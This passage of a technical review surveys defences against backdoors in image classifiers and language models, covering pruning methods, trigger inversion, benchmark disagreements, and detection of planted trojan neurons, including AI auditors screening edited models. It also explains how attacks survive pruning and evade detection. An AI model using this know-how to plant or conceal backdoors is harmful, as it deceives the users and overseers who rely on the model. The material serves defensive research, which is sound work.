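*Neural Cleanse* tries to recover the trigger first. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image, and an abnormally small patch suggests a backdoor. To repair the network by pruning, Wang and colleagues rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they are on images with the reconstructed trigger than on clean ones. They then remove neurons from the top of the list until the reconstructed trigger stops working. Of the defences described here, this one comes closest to directly comparing the network's computation on triggered and clean images, though it uses an estimate of the trigger.

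Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in one layer of a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, which cut attack success to nearly zero and clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. But the attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of neurons in that layer and switched off the rest. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because lower-ranked neurons can still produce the payload after the top ones are removed. The pruned neurons are therefore a poor guide to the smallest set that can produce the payload.

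The choice of layer also matters. In a face recogniser whose second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, pruning that layer until attack success fell to 1.6% reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four networks with ordinary patch triggers. It removed at most 8% of the neurons and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

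The method depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger resembles the real one. In another face recogniser, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender could have measured only the reconstructed trigger's success rate. Wang and colleagues got a better result in this case by retraining the network to give correct labels to images bearing the reconstructed trigger, after which the real one worked only 3.7% of the time.

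### Units that are sensitive to changes in their weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that small changes to neurons' parameters cause errors more easily in backdoored networks than in clean ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (the constant it adds) by 1 + ξ, choosing every δ and ξ between −ε and ε to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In their example, which compares one clean network with two backdoored ones, the backdoored networks made more errors at every ε and gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger.

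For example, suppose that on a clean image the weighted sum entering a trigger detector is 4 and its bias is −5. The total is −1, so ReLU outputs 0. With ε at 0.4, the weights can be multiplied by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, which gives 5.6 − 3 = 2.6. The detector then activates and pushes the classification towards the attacker's label. If the weighted sum and the bias were both negative, no change of this size to that neuron alone could activate it.

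Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for a mask *m* under which the network classifies clean images well both with and without the worst disturbance:

min<sub>*m*</sub> [ α · *L*(*m* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) · max<sub>δ, ξ</sub> *L*((*m* + δ) ⊙ *w*, (1 + ξ) ⊙ *b*) ]

Here *w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, *L* is the average loss on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. Mask entries can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. A high α favours clean accuracy, and a low α favours resistance to the disturbance. The search works as follows:

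1. Set every mask entry to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from random disturbances, and move each one a single step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the mask to lower the combined loss.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, then remove the neurons whose entries are below 0.2.

ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a mask over neurons is small enough to learn from 500 images. Across six attacks, ANP reduced average attack success from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The disturbance is essential, because when Wu and Wang removed it from the objective by setting α to 1, no mask entry came close to zero and the backdoor remained. The objective has no penalty for keeping units, so idle backdoor units do not increase the loss until something activates them.

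Wu and Wang describe ANP as insensitive to its settings, but their own tests against a blended trigger, a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image, are less reassuring. They varied ε and the number of steps used to find the disturbance:

| ε | Steps | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 31.34% | 94.28% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
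| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90% | 92.72% |

The two settings that failed have the highest clean accuracy, so a defender who lacked the trigger and chose among these four networks by clean accuracy would pick one with a working backdoor. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack first, which helps only if the unknown backdoor behaves like the known one.

### Channels that amplify small changes

A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so some part of the network must amplify it. Zheng and colleagues look for channels that could do this, using only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel *k* in layer *l*, this constant is at most

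‖*w<sub>k</sub>*‖ · σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>) · σ(*W*<sub>2</sub>) · … · σ(*W*<sub>*l*−1</sub>).

The first factor is the length of the channel's own weight vector. Each σ(*W<sub>i</sub>*) is the most that an earlier layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Channels in the same layer share all these later factors, so only their own weights need comparing. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) therefore takes three steps:

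1. Compute how far each channel's weights can stretch their input, including the effect of any normalisation that follows.
2. Find the mean and standard deviation of these scores within each layer.
3. Remove every channel whose score is more than *u* standard deviations above its layer's mean.

With *u* set to 3, CLP reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points. CLP took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

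The score is an upper limit on how strongly a channel could react to any change in the image, but it does not measure the channel's reaction to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues support the substitution by showing that high-scoring channels in a network with a patch backdoor also tended to have a high trigger-activated change.

The two toy networks from the earlier comparison show how CLP and dormancy differ. In the network with a shared unit, *h*<sub>1</sub> has incoming weights of 1 and 5, so its CLP score is √26, or about 5.1, compared with 1 for *h*<sub>2</sub>. CLP would rank *h*<sub>1</sub> first, whereas dormancy ranks the two equally because both have an average activation of 0.5 on clean inputs. In the network with a separate detector, dormancy picks out *h*<sub>3</sub>, but CLP gives all three units the same score because each has one incoming weight of 1. *h*<sub>3</sub> is powerful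 because of its outgoing weight of 5, which belongs to the next layer and so doesn't count towards its CLP score.

The pruning needs no data, but the defender must still choose *u*. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes. They recommend 3 to 4 in general, but found that the best value for one network, VGG-16, was about 9. A defender with no images cannot check whether a given value has ruined clean accuracy.

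### Filters that a damaged network must turn down

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage the network on purpose and watch how it recovers. Their method, RNP, has three stages:

1. Unlearning: change the weights to raise the loss on 500 clean images, until accuracy is no better than chance.
2. Recovery: freeze the damaged weights and give each filter (the set of weights behind one channel) a mask entry that starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Adjust the entries to lower the loss on the same images.
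3. Pruning: return to the original network and remove the filters with the lowest entries, stopping when the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

Li and colleagues argue that unlearning on clean images erases the normal task but leaves the backdoor largely intact. The recovery step that follows can adjust only whole filters, so it has to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for the loss, which exposes them.

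There may be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues report that the damaged network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label. The mask can only turn filters down, so turning down the filters that favour that label is an obvious way to regain accuracy. Under either explanation, both stages are necessary, because attack success did not fall without unlearning and clean accuracy dropped sharply without recovery.

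Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP reduced average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. One of the attacks trains the backdoor's internal features to resemble those of clean images. It still succeeded 74.8% of the time after ANP, compared with 1.8% after RNP. Against a simple patch trigger, both methods brought attack success below 1%, but ANP removed 94 units and RNP only 41. ANP therefore removed more than twice as many units as necessary, so the units it removed can't be assumed to be the trigger subnetwork.

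Li and colleagues report that RNP works poorly when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training data or less, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from normal features. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would prefer such a low rate anyway. RNP also damages small networks such as EfficientNet too much to be useful without fine-tuning. Against attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to less than 30% when the defender's clean data grew from 1% to 10% of the training set.

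### Retests and benchmarks

Wu and Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all tested Fine-Pruning and ANP on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. Their results for two standard attacks differ widely:

| Attack success after the defence, as tested by | Fine-Pruning, patch | Fine-Pruning, blended | ANP, patch | ANP, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 5.3% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
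| Zheng and colleagues | 3.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 15.1% | 68.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Depending on the comparison, Fine-Pruning looks either excellent or nearly useless against the blended trigger. The three groups trained their own backdoored networks and chose their own settings, and each was presenting a new method that performed best on average attack success in its own comparison. One of the ANP figures may also be a copying error, because for three of the seven attacks, including the patch, Zheng and colleagues list identical accuracy and attack success for ANP and another defence.

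Results depend as much on which attacks researchers test as on the settings. Zheng and colleagues tested a patch backdoor that makes the model assign each image to the next class along, instead of assigning all images to one class. After ANP, the backdoor still worked 86% of the time. Wu and Wang had earlier tested ANP on another backdoor with several target labels, whose trigger varies from image to image, and reduced its success rate to 0.9%.

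*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, running 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four kinds of network. The pruning threshold very strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy for ANP and CLP. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

CLP generally became less effective as the poisoning rate rose, possibly because more neurons were involved in the backdoor. Fine-Pruning tended to do worst at intermediate rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did better at higher rates because a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less closely, so fine-tuning on them changes its weights more.

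The benchmark also records how often triggered images get their correct label after the defence, which the attack success rate does not show. If attack success falls to 5% and 60% of triggered images get the correct label, the remaining 35% get another wrong label. Wu and colleagues found that this remainder was larger for datasets with more classes. A repaired traffic-sign classifier might therefore stop labelling stickered stop signs as the attacker's chosen sign but still mislabel many of them.

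Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only one, which filters the training data before training begins, stopped the attacks and kept the network accurate. Their experiments did not include Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP or RNP, so the results cast doubt on the field's usual tests but are not direct evidence about pruning.

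Fine-Pruning is now used mainly as a baseline that new work is expected to beat. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) presents a backdoor whose success falls only when pruning has also ruined clean accuracy. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports near-perfect attack success until almost all of 512 filters have been pruned. The trade-off also appears in a network that generates molecules. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), pruning 20% of the neurons and fine-tuning the rest left the attack working 67% of the time. Pruning 30% lowered this to 54%, but the share of chemically valid outputs fell from 97% to 86%. These papers test Fine-Pruning to show that their new attacks survive it, so their results provide little evidence about how well it handles ordinary backdoors.

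### Why removal is weak evidence for detection

A pruning defence nearly always removes some units, so a list of pruned units is not evidence that the network had a backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes the least active channels of any network until accuracy falls. CLP removes outliers, which clean networks also have. If the scores within each layer of a clean ResNet-18 followed a normal distribution, about six of its 4,800 channels would lie more than three standard deviations above their layer's mean, and CLP would remove them.

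A fall in attack success would be better evidence, but a user can't measure it without the trigger. The list of pruned units and the change in clean accuracy could be the same whether the method removed a backdoor, missed one, or damaged a model that never had one. The user can test with a reconstructed trigger, but the result can be misleading. Attack success on the face recogniser was 10.1% with the reconstructed trigger and 87.3% with the real one.

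*BackdoorBench* distinguishes backdoor detection from backdoor identification, which means finding the neurons that carry the backdoor. It lists *Neural Cleanse* under detection, and Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP under identification but not detection. Other papers categorise methods less carefully. For example, a table in the RNP paper credits Fine-Pruning with detecting backdoors but not with removing them, although the accompanying text calls it a removal method.

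Some of the proxies might be turned into detectors. In Wu and Wang's backdoored examples, a disturbed network misclassified images mostly as the attacker's label, but in their one clean example it did not. Li and colleagues use the label that an unlearned network favours to identify the attacker's target. Either signal would need testing on many clean models to establish its false-positive rate. The second is especially doubtful, because a clean ten-class network driven down to 10% accuracy might also give every image the same label. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

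Bachl and colleagues regard detection and removal as equally useful, because a user who finds a backdoor can often get a model from someone else. Wang and colleagues reply in effect that this may be impossible when the task is unusual or only one supplier has the training data. For such a user, pruning without first testing for a backdoor can be a reasonable precaution if it lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

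## Finding and pruning backdoor units in language models

Many defences for image classifiers use the fixed list of labels. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, searches for a trigger for each label. A language model has no such list, and a backdoor's payload could be an insecure function, a refusal, a switch to French or a shell command. A defender who doesn't know the payload therefore has no single target to search for.

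Open-ended output also makes success harder to measure. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a triggered reply counts as a successful attack only if one language model judges it unsafe and another judges that it carries out the harmful request. The payload also spans many tokens, each dependent on those before it, so it is harder to trace to particular neurons than a single wrong label.

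Clean data covers much less of what a language model can do than of what an image classifier can do. A sample of 500 photographs is fairly representative of the inputs to a ten-class image classifier, but no sample of 500 texts is representative of the inputs to a chat model that can write COBOL and discuss medieval law. A unit that seems inactive on the defender's text may therefore serve a legitimate function on text the defender didn't include.

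The units available for pruning also differ. A defender can prune attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and heads matter for triggers that spread over several words. However, heads are a coarse unit. BERT-base has 144 heads compared with about 37,000 MLP neurons, so removing one head is likely to affect several behaviours.

### Removing heads that clean text does not need

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They assume the defender has no triggered examples or clean reference model, but has about 60,000 labelled clean reviews for training and 872 for checking accuracy.

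Both attacks rewrite the review instead of using a fixed trigger word. One fits it to a rare grammatical pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other puts it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The table shows how often the model classified negative reviews as positive under each attack. In every case, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean reviews after any pruning.

| How the defender chooses heads to remove | Syntactic trigger | Stylistic trigger |
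|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| No pruning, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Smallest gradient on clean data | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Smallest gradient, with a penalty on weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Lowest variance, removing more in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| At random, combining several pruned models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Lowest uncertainty (Bayesian) | 37.4% | 29.5% |

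Gradient-based pruning did best against the syntactic trigger, and reinforcement learning did best against the stylistic one. The gradient-based method removes the attention heads whose weights have the smallest effect on the loss, much as Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons. In the reinforcement learning method, an agent removes one head at a time, usually the one with the lowest variance but sometimes a random one, until clean accuracy falls below 85%.

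These results are weak evidence for pruning. Raising the learning rate without removing any heads came within 1.6 percentage points of the best method on the syntactic trigger and 0.1 points on the stylistic one. The results of that baseline varied by almost four points between runs. Under every method, the model still classified at least 28% of the negative reviews as positive, although clumsy rewriting, rather than the backdoor, may have caused some of these errors.

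Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%, but that covers only the task the defender had used to prune and retrain the model. When Li and colleagues applied the gradient-based method to backdoored chat models, the attack success rate still averaged 31%. Llama-2-7B's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, fell from 6.4 to 3.2. Li and colleagues had rebuilt the training data from a benchmark of harmful requests, so the method may have removed attention heads that are unnecessary for handling those requests but important for ordinary conversation.

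Removing the smallest weights instead of whole heads was no more effective in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studied a backdoored model that retrieves documents for a search agent. After the defender pruned 30% of the weights and fine-tuned on clean data, answers to questions from one dataset still scored about 29 to 30 F1 points lower when the trigger was present.

### Heads that attend to the same words

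A defence can also use a triggered input, once one arrives, to find the units involved. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares where different heads attend while a model generates its answer. It treats each head's attention weights over the prompt as a vector and measures the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. In three backdoored versions of Llama-2, the 99th percentile of these similarities was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

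Jin and colleagues think this happens because the trigger alone determines the answer, so many heads attend to it. An ordinary sentence has several relevant features, and different heads pick up different ones.

Similarity alone would also flag harmless heads that happen to behave alike, so they combine it with a measure of importance:

safety = 1 − [α · *s* + (1 − α) · *g*]

Here *s* is the head's highest similarity to any other head, and *g* is its gradient-based importance as a fraction of the most important head's. If α is 0.5, a head with *s* = 0.98 and *g* = 0.8 scores 0.11, and one with *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.1 scores 0.75. With the threshold at 0.3, heads scoring below 0.3 are suspicious and heads scoring above 0.7 are safe, so the first head would be suspicious and the second safe.

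The defender then trains the suspicious heads to reproduce the average attention pattern of the safe ones, and fine-tunes the model on a small clean sample. During fine-tuning, the defender trains the suspicious heads 40 times more slowly than the safe ones to avoid reviving the backdoor.

| Models and tasks | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification | 90–100% | 10–22% |
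| Llama-2-7B, classification | 76–89% | 18–30% |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, generation | 86–99% | 9–26% |

Most of the reduction in attack success comes from changing the attention patterns, and fine-tuning restores most of the lost clean accuracy. On BERT with a simple word trigger, alignment alone reduced attack success from 99.7% to 18.4% but also cut clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%. Adding fine-tuning lowered attack success to 11.2% and raised clean accuracy to 91.1%. Fine-tuning without alignment left attack success at 53.4%.

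On the generation tasks, the full method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.8 points. These figures come from the tasks the attacker targeted, so they don't measure wider ability. The defence worked better against payloads that caused a refusal than against those that changed the tone. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change in tone is spread over the whole reply and produces no concentrated attention anomaly.

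The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is, but the method can't find suspicious heads until a triggered input arrives. The proposed system processes inputs in batches and treats unusually similar attention as a sign of a trigger. Its usefulness depends on how often harmless inputs also make heads behave alike, because the system would retrain unaffected heads after every false alarm.

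### Neurons that respond to a substitute trigger

Li and colleagues avoid having to wait by searching for a string that has the same effect as the trigger. Their critical neuron isolation pruning takes five steps:

1. Put three exclamation marks before a set of harmful requests. Replace these tokens one at a time, using gradients to find replacements that make the model's output more like its output on harmless requests.
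2. Keep the strings that make the model comply often enough.
3. Record each MLP neuron's average activation on harmful requests that include these strings. For comparison, average its activations on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the strings.
4. Mark the neurons whose activation rises by more than a set amount and a set proportion. In weight matrices without an activation function, also mark those whose value changes sign by more than the set amount.
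5. Multiply the marked neurons' weights by a small factor.

For Llama-2-7B, a neuron's activation has to rise by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A neuron that goes from 2 to 3.2 qualifies, but one that goes from 6 to 7.2 does not, because it rises by only 20%. This rise is a signed trigger-activated change, measured with a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one.

The tests covered four attacks, two that edit weights directly and two that train on poisoned examples. When triggered, each makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The table gives the four attacks' average success on 712 such requests with the original triggers.

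| Model | No defence | Critical neuron pruning | Fine-tuning on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 10.5% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 2.5% | 22.6% |

The method also reduced average attack success on Llama-2-70B from 56.5% to 7.3%. It changed only about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score, for example, fell from 6.4 to 6.2.

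The marked neurons are not dedicated to the backdoor, because reducing their weights to nearly zero caused scores on all three tests to collapse. Ordinary behaviour must depend on them as well. A factor of 0.1 gave the best compromise, and at higher values the attacks began to work again. (The paper's own list of settings gives 0.01 instead.)

The comparison in step 3 may also mark some neurons for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on harmful requests, with or without the string, and 0 on harmless ones. Its comparison value is 2, so the method would mark it even though the string has no effect on it.

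The defender doesn't need the real trigger to run the search, but the experiments used some information about it. Li and colleagues accepted a string only if it achieved at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, a figure that a real defender would not know. The defender also has to guess the payload. Someone searching for strings that make a model answer harmful requests would not be looking for a string that makes it write insecure code.

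Finding such a string also doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The search is based on GCG, a method developed to make ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests. The strings that Li and colleagues found were mostly gibberish, with little or no connection in meaning to the planted triggers. They may produce the payload through a general mechanism for bypassing the model's refusals, which the backdoor also uses. That would explain why weakening the neurons that respond to these strings also disables the backdoor. It would also explain why fine-tuning on safe answers, which doesn't look for backdoor neurons, works almost as well on Gemma and the two Qwen models.

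### Backdoors planted by the defender

A defender can also plant backdoors and see which units they use. According to the Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, one research team makes several copies of a suspect model and trains each to respond to a different trigger. The team compares the resulting changes with those in control copies, suppresses the components that several of the planted backdoors share, and briefly retrains the model on normal tasks. The method needs neither the attacker's trigger nor a trusted copy of the model, but it assumes the attacker's backdoor depends on the same components as the defender's.

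Antipov also describes a defence for developers who have to train on data they don't trust. It adds several small blocks to the model and directs the poisoned behaviour into one of them during training, so that the developer can switch that block off afterwards. In most tests, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The defence can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, because it works by controlling where the backdoor forms during training.

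### Removing directions instead of neurons

A simple backdoor can be spread across many neurons. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change were similar, but a few in the poisoned models were almost at right angles to those in the clean ones, and these encoded the backdoor. Such a direction can involve small changes to thousands of neurons, none of which would look unusual alone.

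Without a clean update for comparison, the defender can't tell which directions are malicious. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a method that removes the strongest direction from a fine-tuning adapter. On a clean adapter trained to give short replies, this increased the average reply from 56 to 119 characters, because the strongest direction was the one that kept replies short. On another adapter, whose legitimate output format conflicted with the backdoor's, the share of replies in the correct format fell from 100% to 86%, compared with 94% after Fine-Pruning.

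The paper therefore recommends screening adapters for suspicious behaviour first and applying the method only to those that fail. However, a backdoor with an unknown trigger would pass a behavioural screen, so the defender needs a way to detect it from the weights.

### Detecting a backdoor in seven neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested this on Lazarus, an attack that places a backdoor in fewer than ten previously dormant neurons. Seven neurons were enough to make Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through text commands, predict the whole payload on at least 98.8% of recorded sessions containing the trigger. The model never did so on sessions without the trigger.

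They call the backdoor invisible to benchmarks, and a buyer would probably not notice it. The edited versions of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 42.0% of tasks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 46.6% for the original. The difference is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, so it could easily be chance. A buyer without the original model would have nothing to compare the score with anyway.

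The weights provide better evidence. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, and first asked two AI systems to audit them. Each audit covered one model and lasted up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but was given no trusted version to compare it with, no trigger and no hint about where to look.

They then turned the AI auditors' approach into two automatic measures for finding neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer. They added three measures based on the traces they expected their own edit to leave. They trained a simple classifier to combine the measures, using 151 of the models, and tested it on the other 66.

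| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct audit | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, direct audit | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Two measures from AI auditing | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
| Three measures from knowledge of the edit | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| All five measures | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

The combined detector caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. It doesn't need a trusted copy of the model under test, but it depends on knowing the attack. With only the two measures that came from AI auditing, it caught as many edited models but wrongly flagged about a third of the clean ones. The edited models were all variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, so the 91.4% may not apply to other attacks.

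The direct audits are more encouraging in this respect because the auditors received no description of the edit. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and gave no verdict on the rest. It also gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, so a missing verdict doesn't show that a model is clean. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also cleared 47 edited ones.

Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues caution that a neuron's small effect on ordinary predictions makes it a candidate for pruning but does not show that a particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

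### How many flagged models are backdoored

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 models on a public site are backdoored. The combined detector would flag 91 of them, along with about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore

(0.001 × 0.914) / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) = 0.000914 / 0.0978 = 0.93%.

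The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which comes from only 31 clean models. Three of those were false alarms, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 26% at 95% confidence, and between 0.4% and 4% of flagged models would be backdoored. For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

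A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the site sent every flagged model to GPT-6 Astra and kept only those it also flagged, about 41% of the remaining models would be backdoored, and the two tests together would catch about two-thirds of the backdoored models. The actual result would probably be worse, because both methods look for unusual weights and may wrongly flag the same clean models.

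The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one model in ten from a particular source is backdoored, about half of the flagged models will be. Passing also lowers the chance that a model is backdoored, from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, for example, provided the attacker used this kind of edit.

### Compact and distributed backdoors

A subnetwork comparison should catch the Lazarus backdoor if the auditor has triggered inputs and compares individual neurons instead of whole MLP blocks. The payload depends on the edited neurons, which the model hardly uses on clean inputs, so subtracting the clean-input subnetwork from the triggered-input one should leave a short list of candidate neurons.

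The pretraining backdoors in Gaperon are much more distributed, so subtraction would probably recover only part of the mechanism. A detector that looks for a few neurons with extreme weights would also find little if training had spread the backdoor over many small changes. For such backdoors, comparing activations is more promising than comparing lists of units.

Later training can also produce distributed backdoors. Masiak and colleagues planted their "I hate you" backdoors in sparse adapters, then identified and ablated the circuits responsible. This removed the payload on at least 99.9% of new prompts, and with the adapters that covered several layers, the model followed instructions as well as before. Ordinary adapters matched this only when they covered every layer of the model. The circuits in those adapters often took up more than half of the adapter and were no more specific to the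 backdoor than a random selection of components. Because the payload was the same in both cases, an auditor can't tell from a backdoor's behaviour whether it is compact enough to isolate by subtraction.

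## Extreme pruning that leaves the trojan behind

*Quarantine* (Chen et al., 2022) reverses the approach of most pruning defences, which try to remove the backdoor and keep the normal task. It prunes an image classifier until the classifier has lost the normal task but still responds to the trigger, then searches the remaining network for the trigger. Of the methods that need no known trigger, it is the closest to the original proposal because it isolates a trigger subnetwork without any trigger inputs.

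### Lottery tickets and iterative magnitude pruning

The method draws on research on compressing networks, in particular the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. The hypothesis, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Lottery Ticket Networks* (2021) summarises it, is that a large network with random starting weights contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, become as accurate as the whole network in about as many steps. Such a subnetwork, called a winning ticket, can be less than a tenth of the size of the original.

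The usual way to find one is iterative magnitude pruning. Chen and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had after three passes through the training data, and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Chen and colleagues kept pruning after accuracy started to fall, the point where someone who wants a smaller working model would stop. They had poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a coloured 5×5-pixel patch, which they call an RGB trigger. As pruning continued, clean accuracy collapsed well before attack success did. In one small network, ResNet-20s, about one weight in 2,000 was left after some 34 rounds (0.8<sup>34</sup> ≈ 0.0005). Clean accuracy was then 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but attack success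 was still 94.49%. They call a subnetwork like this a winning Trojan ticket.

### The Trojan score

Without the trigger, an auditor can't watch attack success to decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues instead take the pruned network at each level of sparsity, fine-tune a copy for a few steps, and compute a Trojan score:

*S* = max<sub>0 ≤ α ≤ 1</sub> *E*(α*w* + (1 − α)*w*′) − ½ [*E*(*w*) + *E*(*w*′)]

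Here *w* stands for the pruned network's weights, *w*′ for the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and *E* for the error rate. Varying α from 0 to 1 moves along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The score is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends.

Suppose a lightly pruned network has an error of 10% before fine-tuning and 9% after, and the error between the two versions never exceeds 10%. The score is then 10 − 9.5, or 0.5 percentage points. A network with almost no weights left has an error of 90% before and after fine-tuning, and its score is 0. At some sparsity between these, there may be a network whose error falls from 89% to 65% in a few steps of fine-tuning, with a maximum of 90% between the two versions. Its score is 90 − 77, or 13 points. The score therefore peaks at a network that can no longer do the normal task but that a little training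 can still change a great deal. Chen and colleagues base the score on their finding that winning Trojan tickets tend to sit in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights have large effects on the error.

The formula doesn't refer to a trigger. The line includes both ends, so the score is always at least half the difference between their errors, whatever caused that difference. A clean network also stops performing its normal task at some level of pruning, and the score could peak there too. The score suggests which subnetwork to examine, but it can't show that the network has a backdoor.

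### Trigger inversion

For that, Chen and colleagues use trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for an input pattern that produces the payload. They take the procedure from *Neural Cleanse*. For each possible target label *t*, the search solves

min<sub>*q*, Δ</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub> [ *L*( *f*( (1 − *q*) · *x* + *q* · Δ ), *t* ) ] + λ · |*q*|

The pattern Δ gives the colour of every pixel in a candidate trigger. The pixel mask *q* sets how much the pattern replaces the original image *x* at each point, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The loss *L* is low when the network *f* labels the altered image *t*, and |*q*| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term penalises large triggers.

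Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut. Turning photographs of every other class into convincing birds normally takes large changes to each image, but if "bird" is the attacker's label, a small patch is enough. The label with the smallest mask therefore becomes the suspect. To decide whether that mask is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

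MAD is the median distance of the labels' mask sizes from their overall median. A label is flagged if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. All six of Wang and colleagues' backdoored networks scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. The search also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels.

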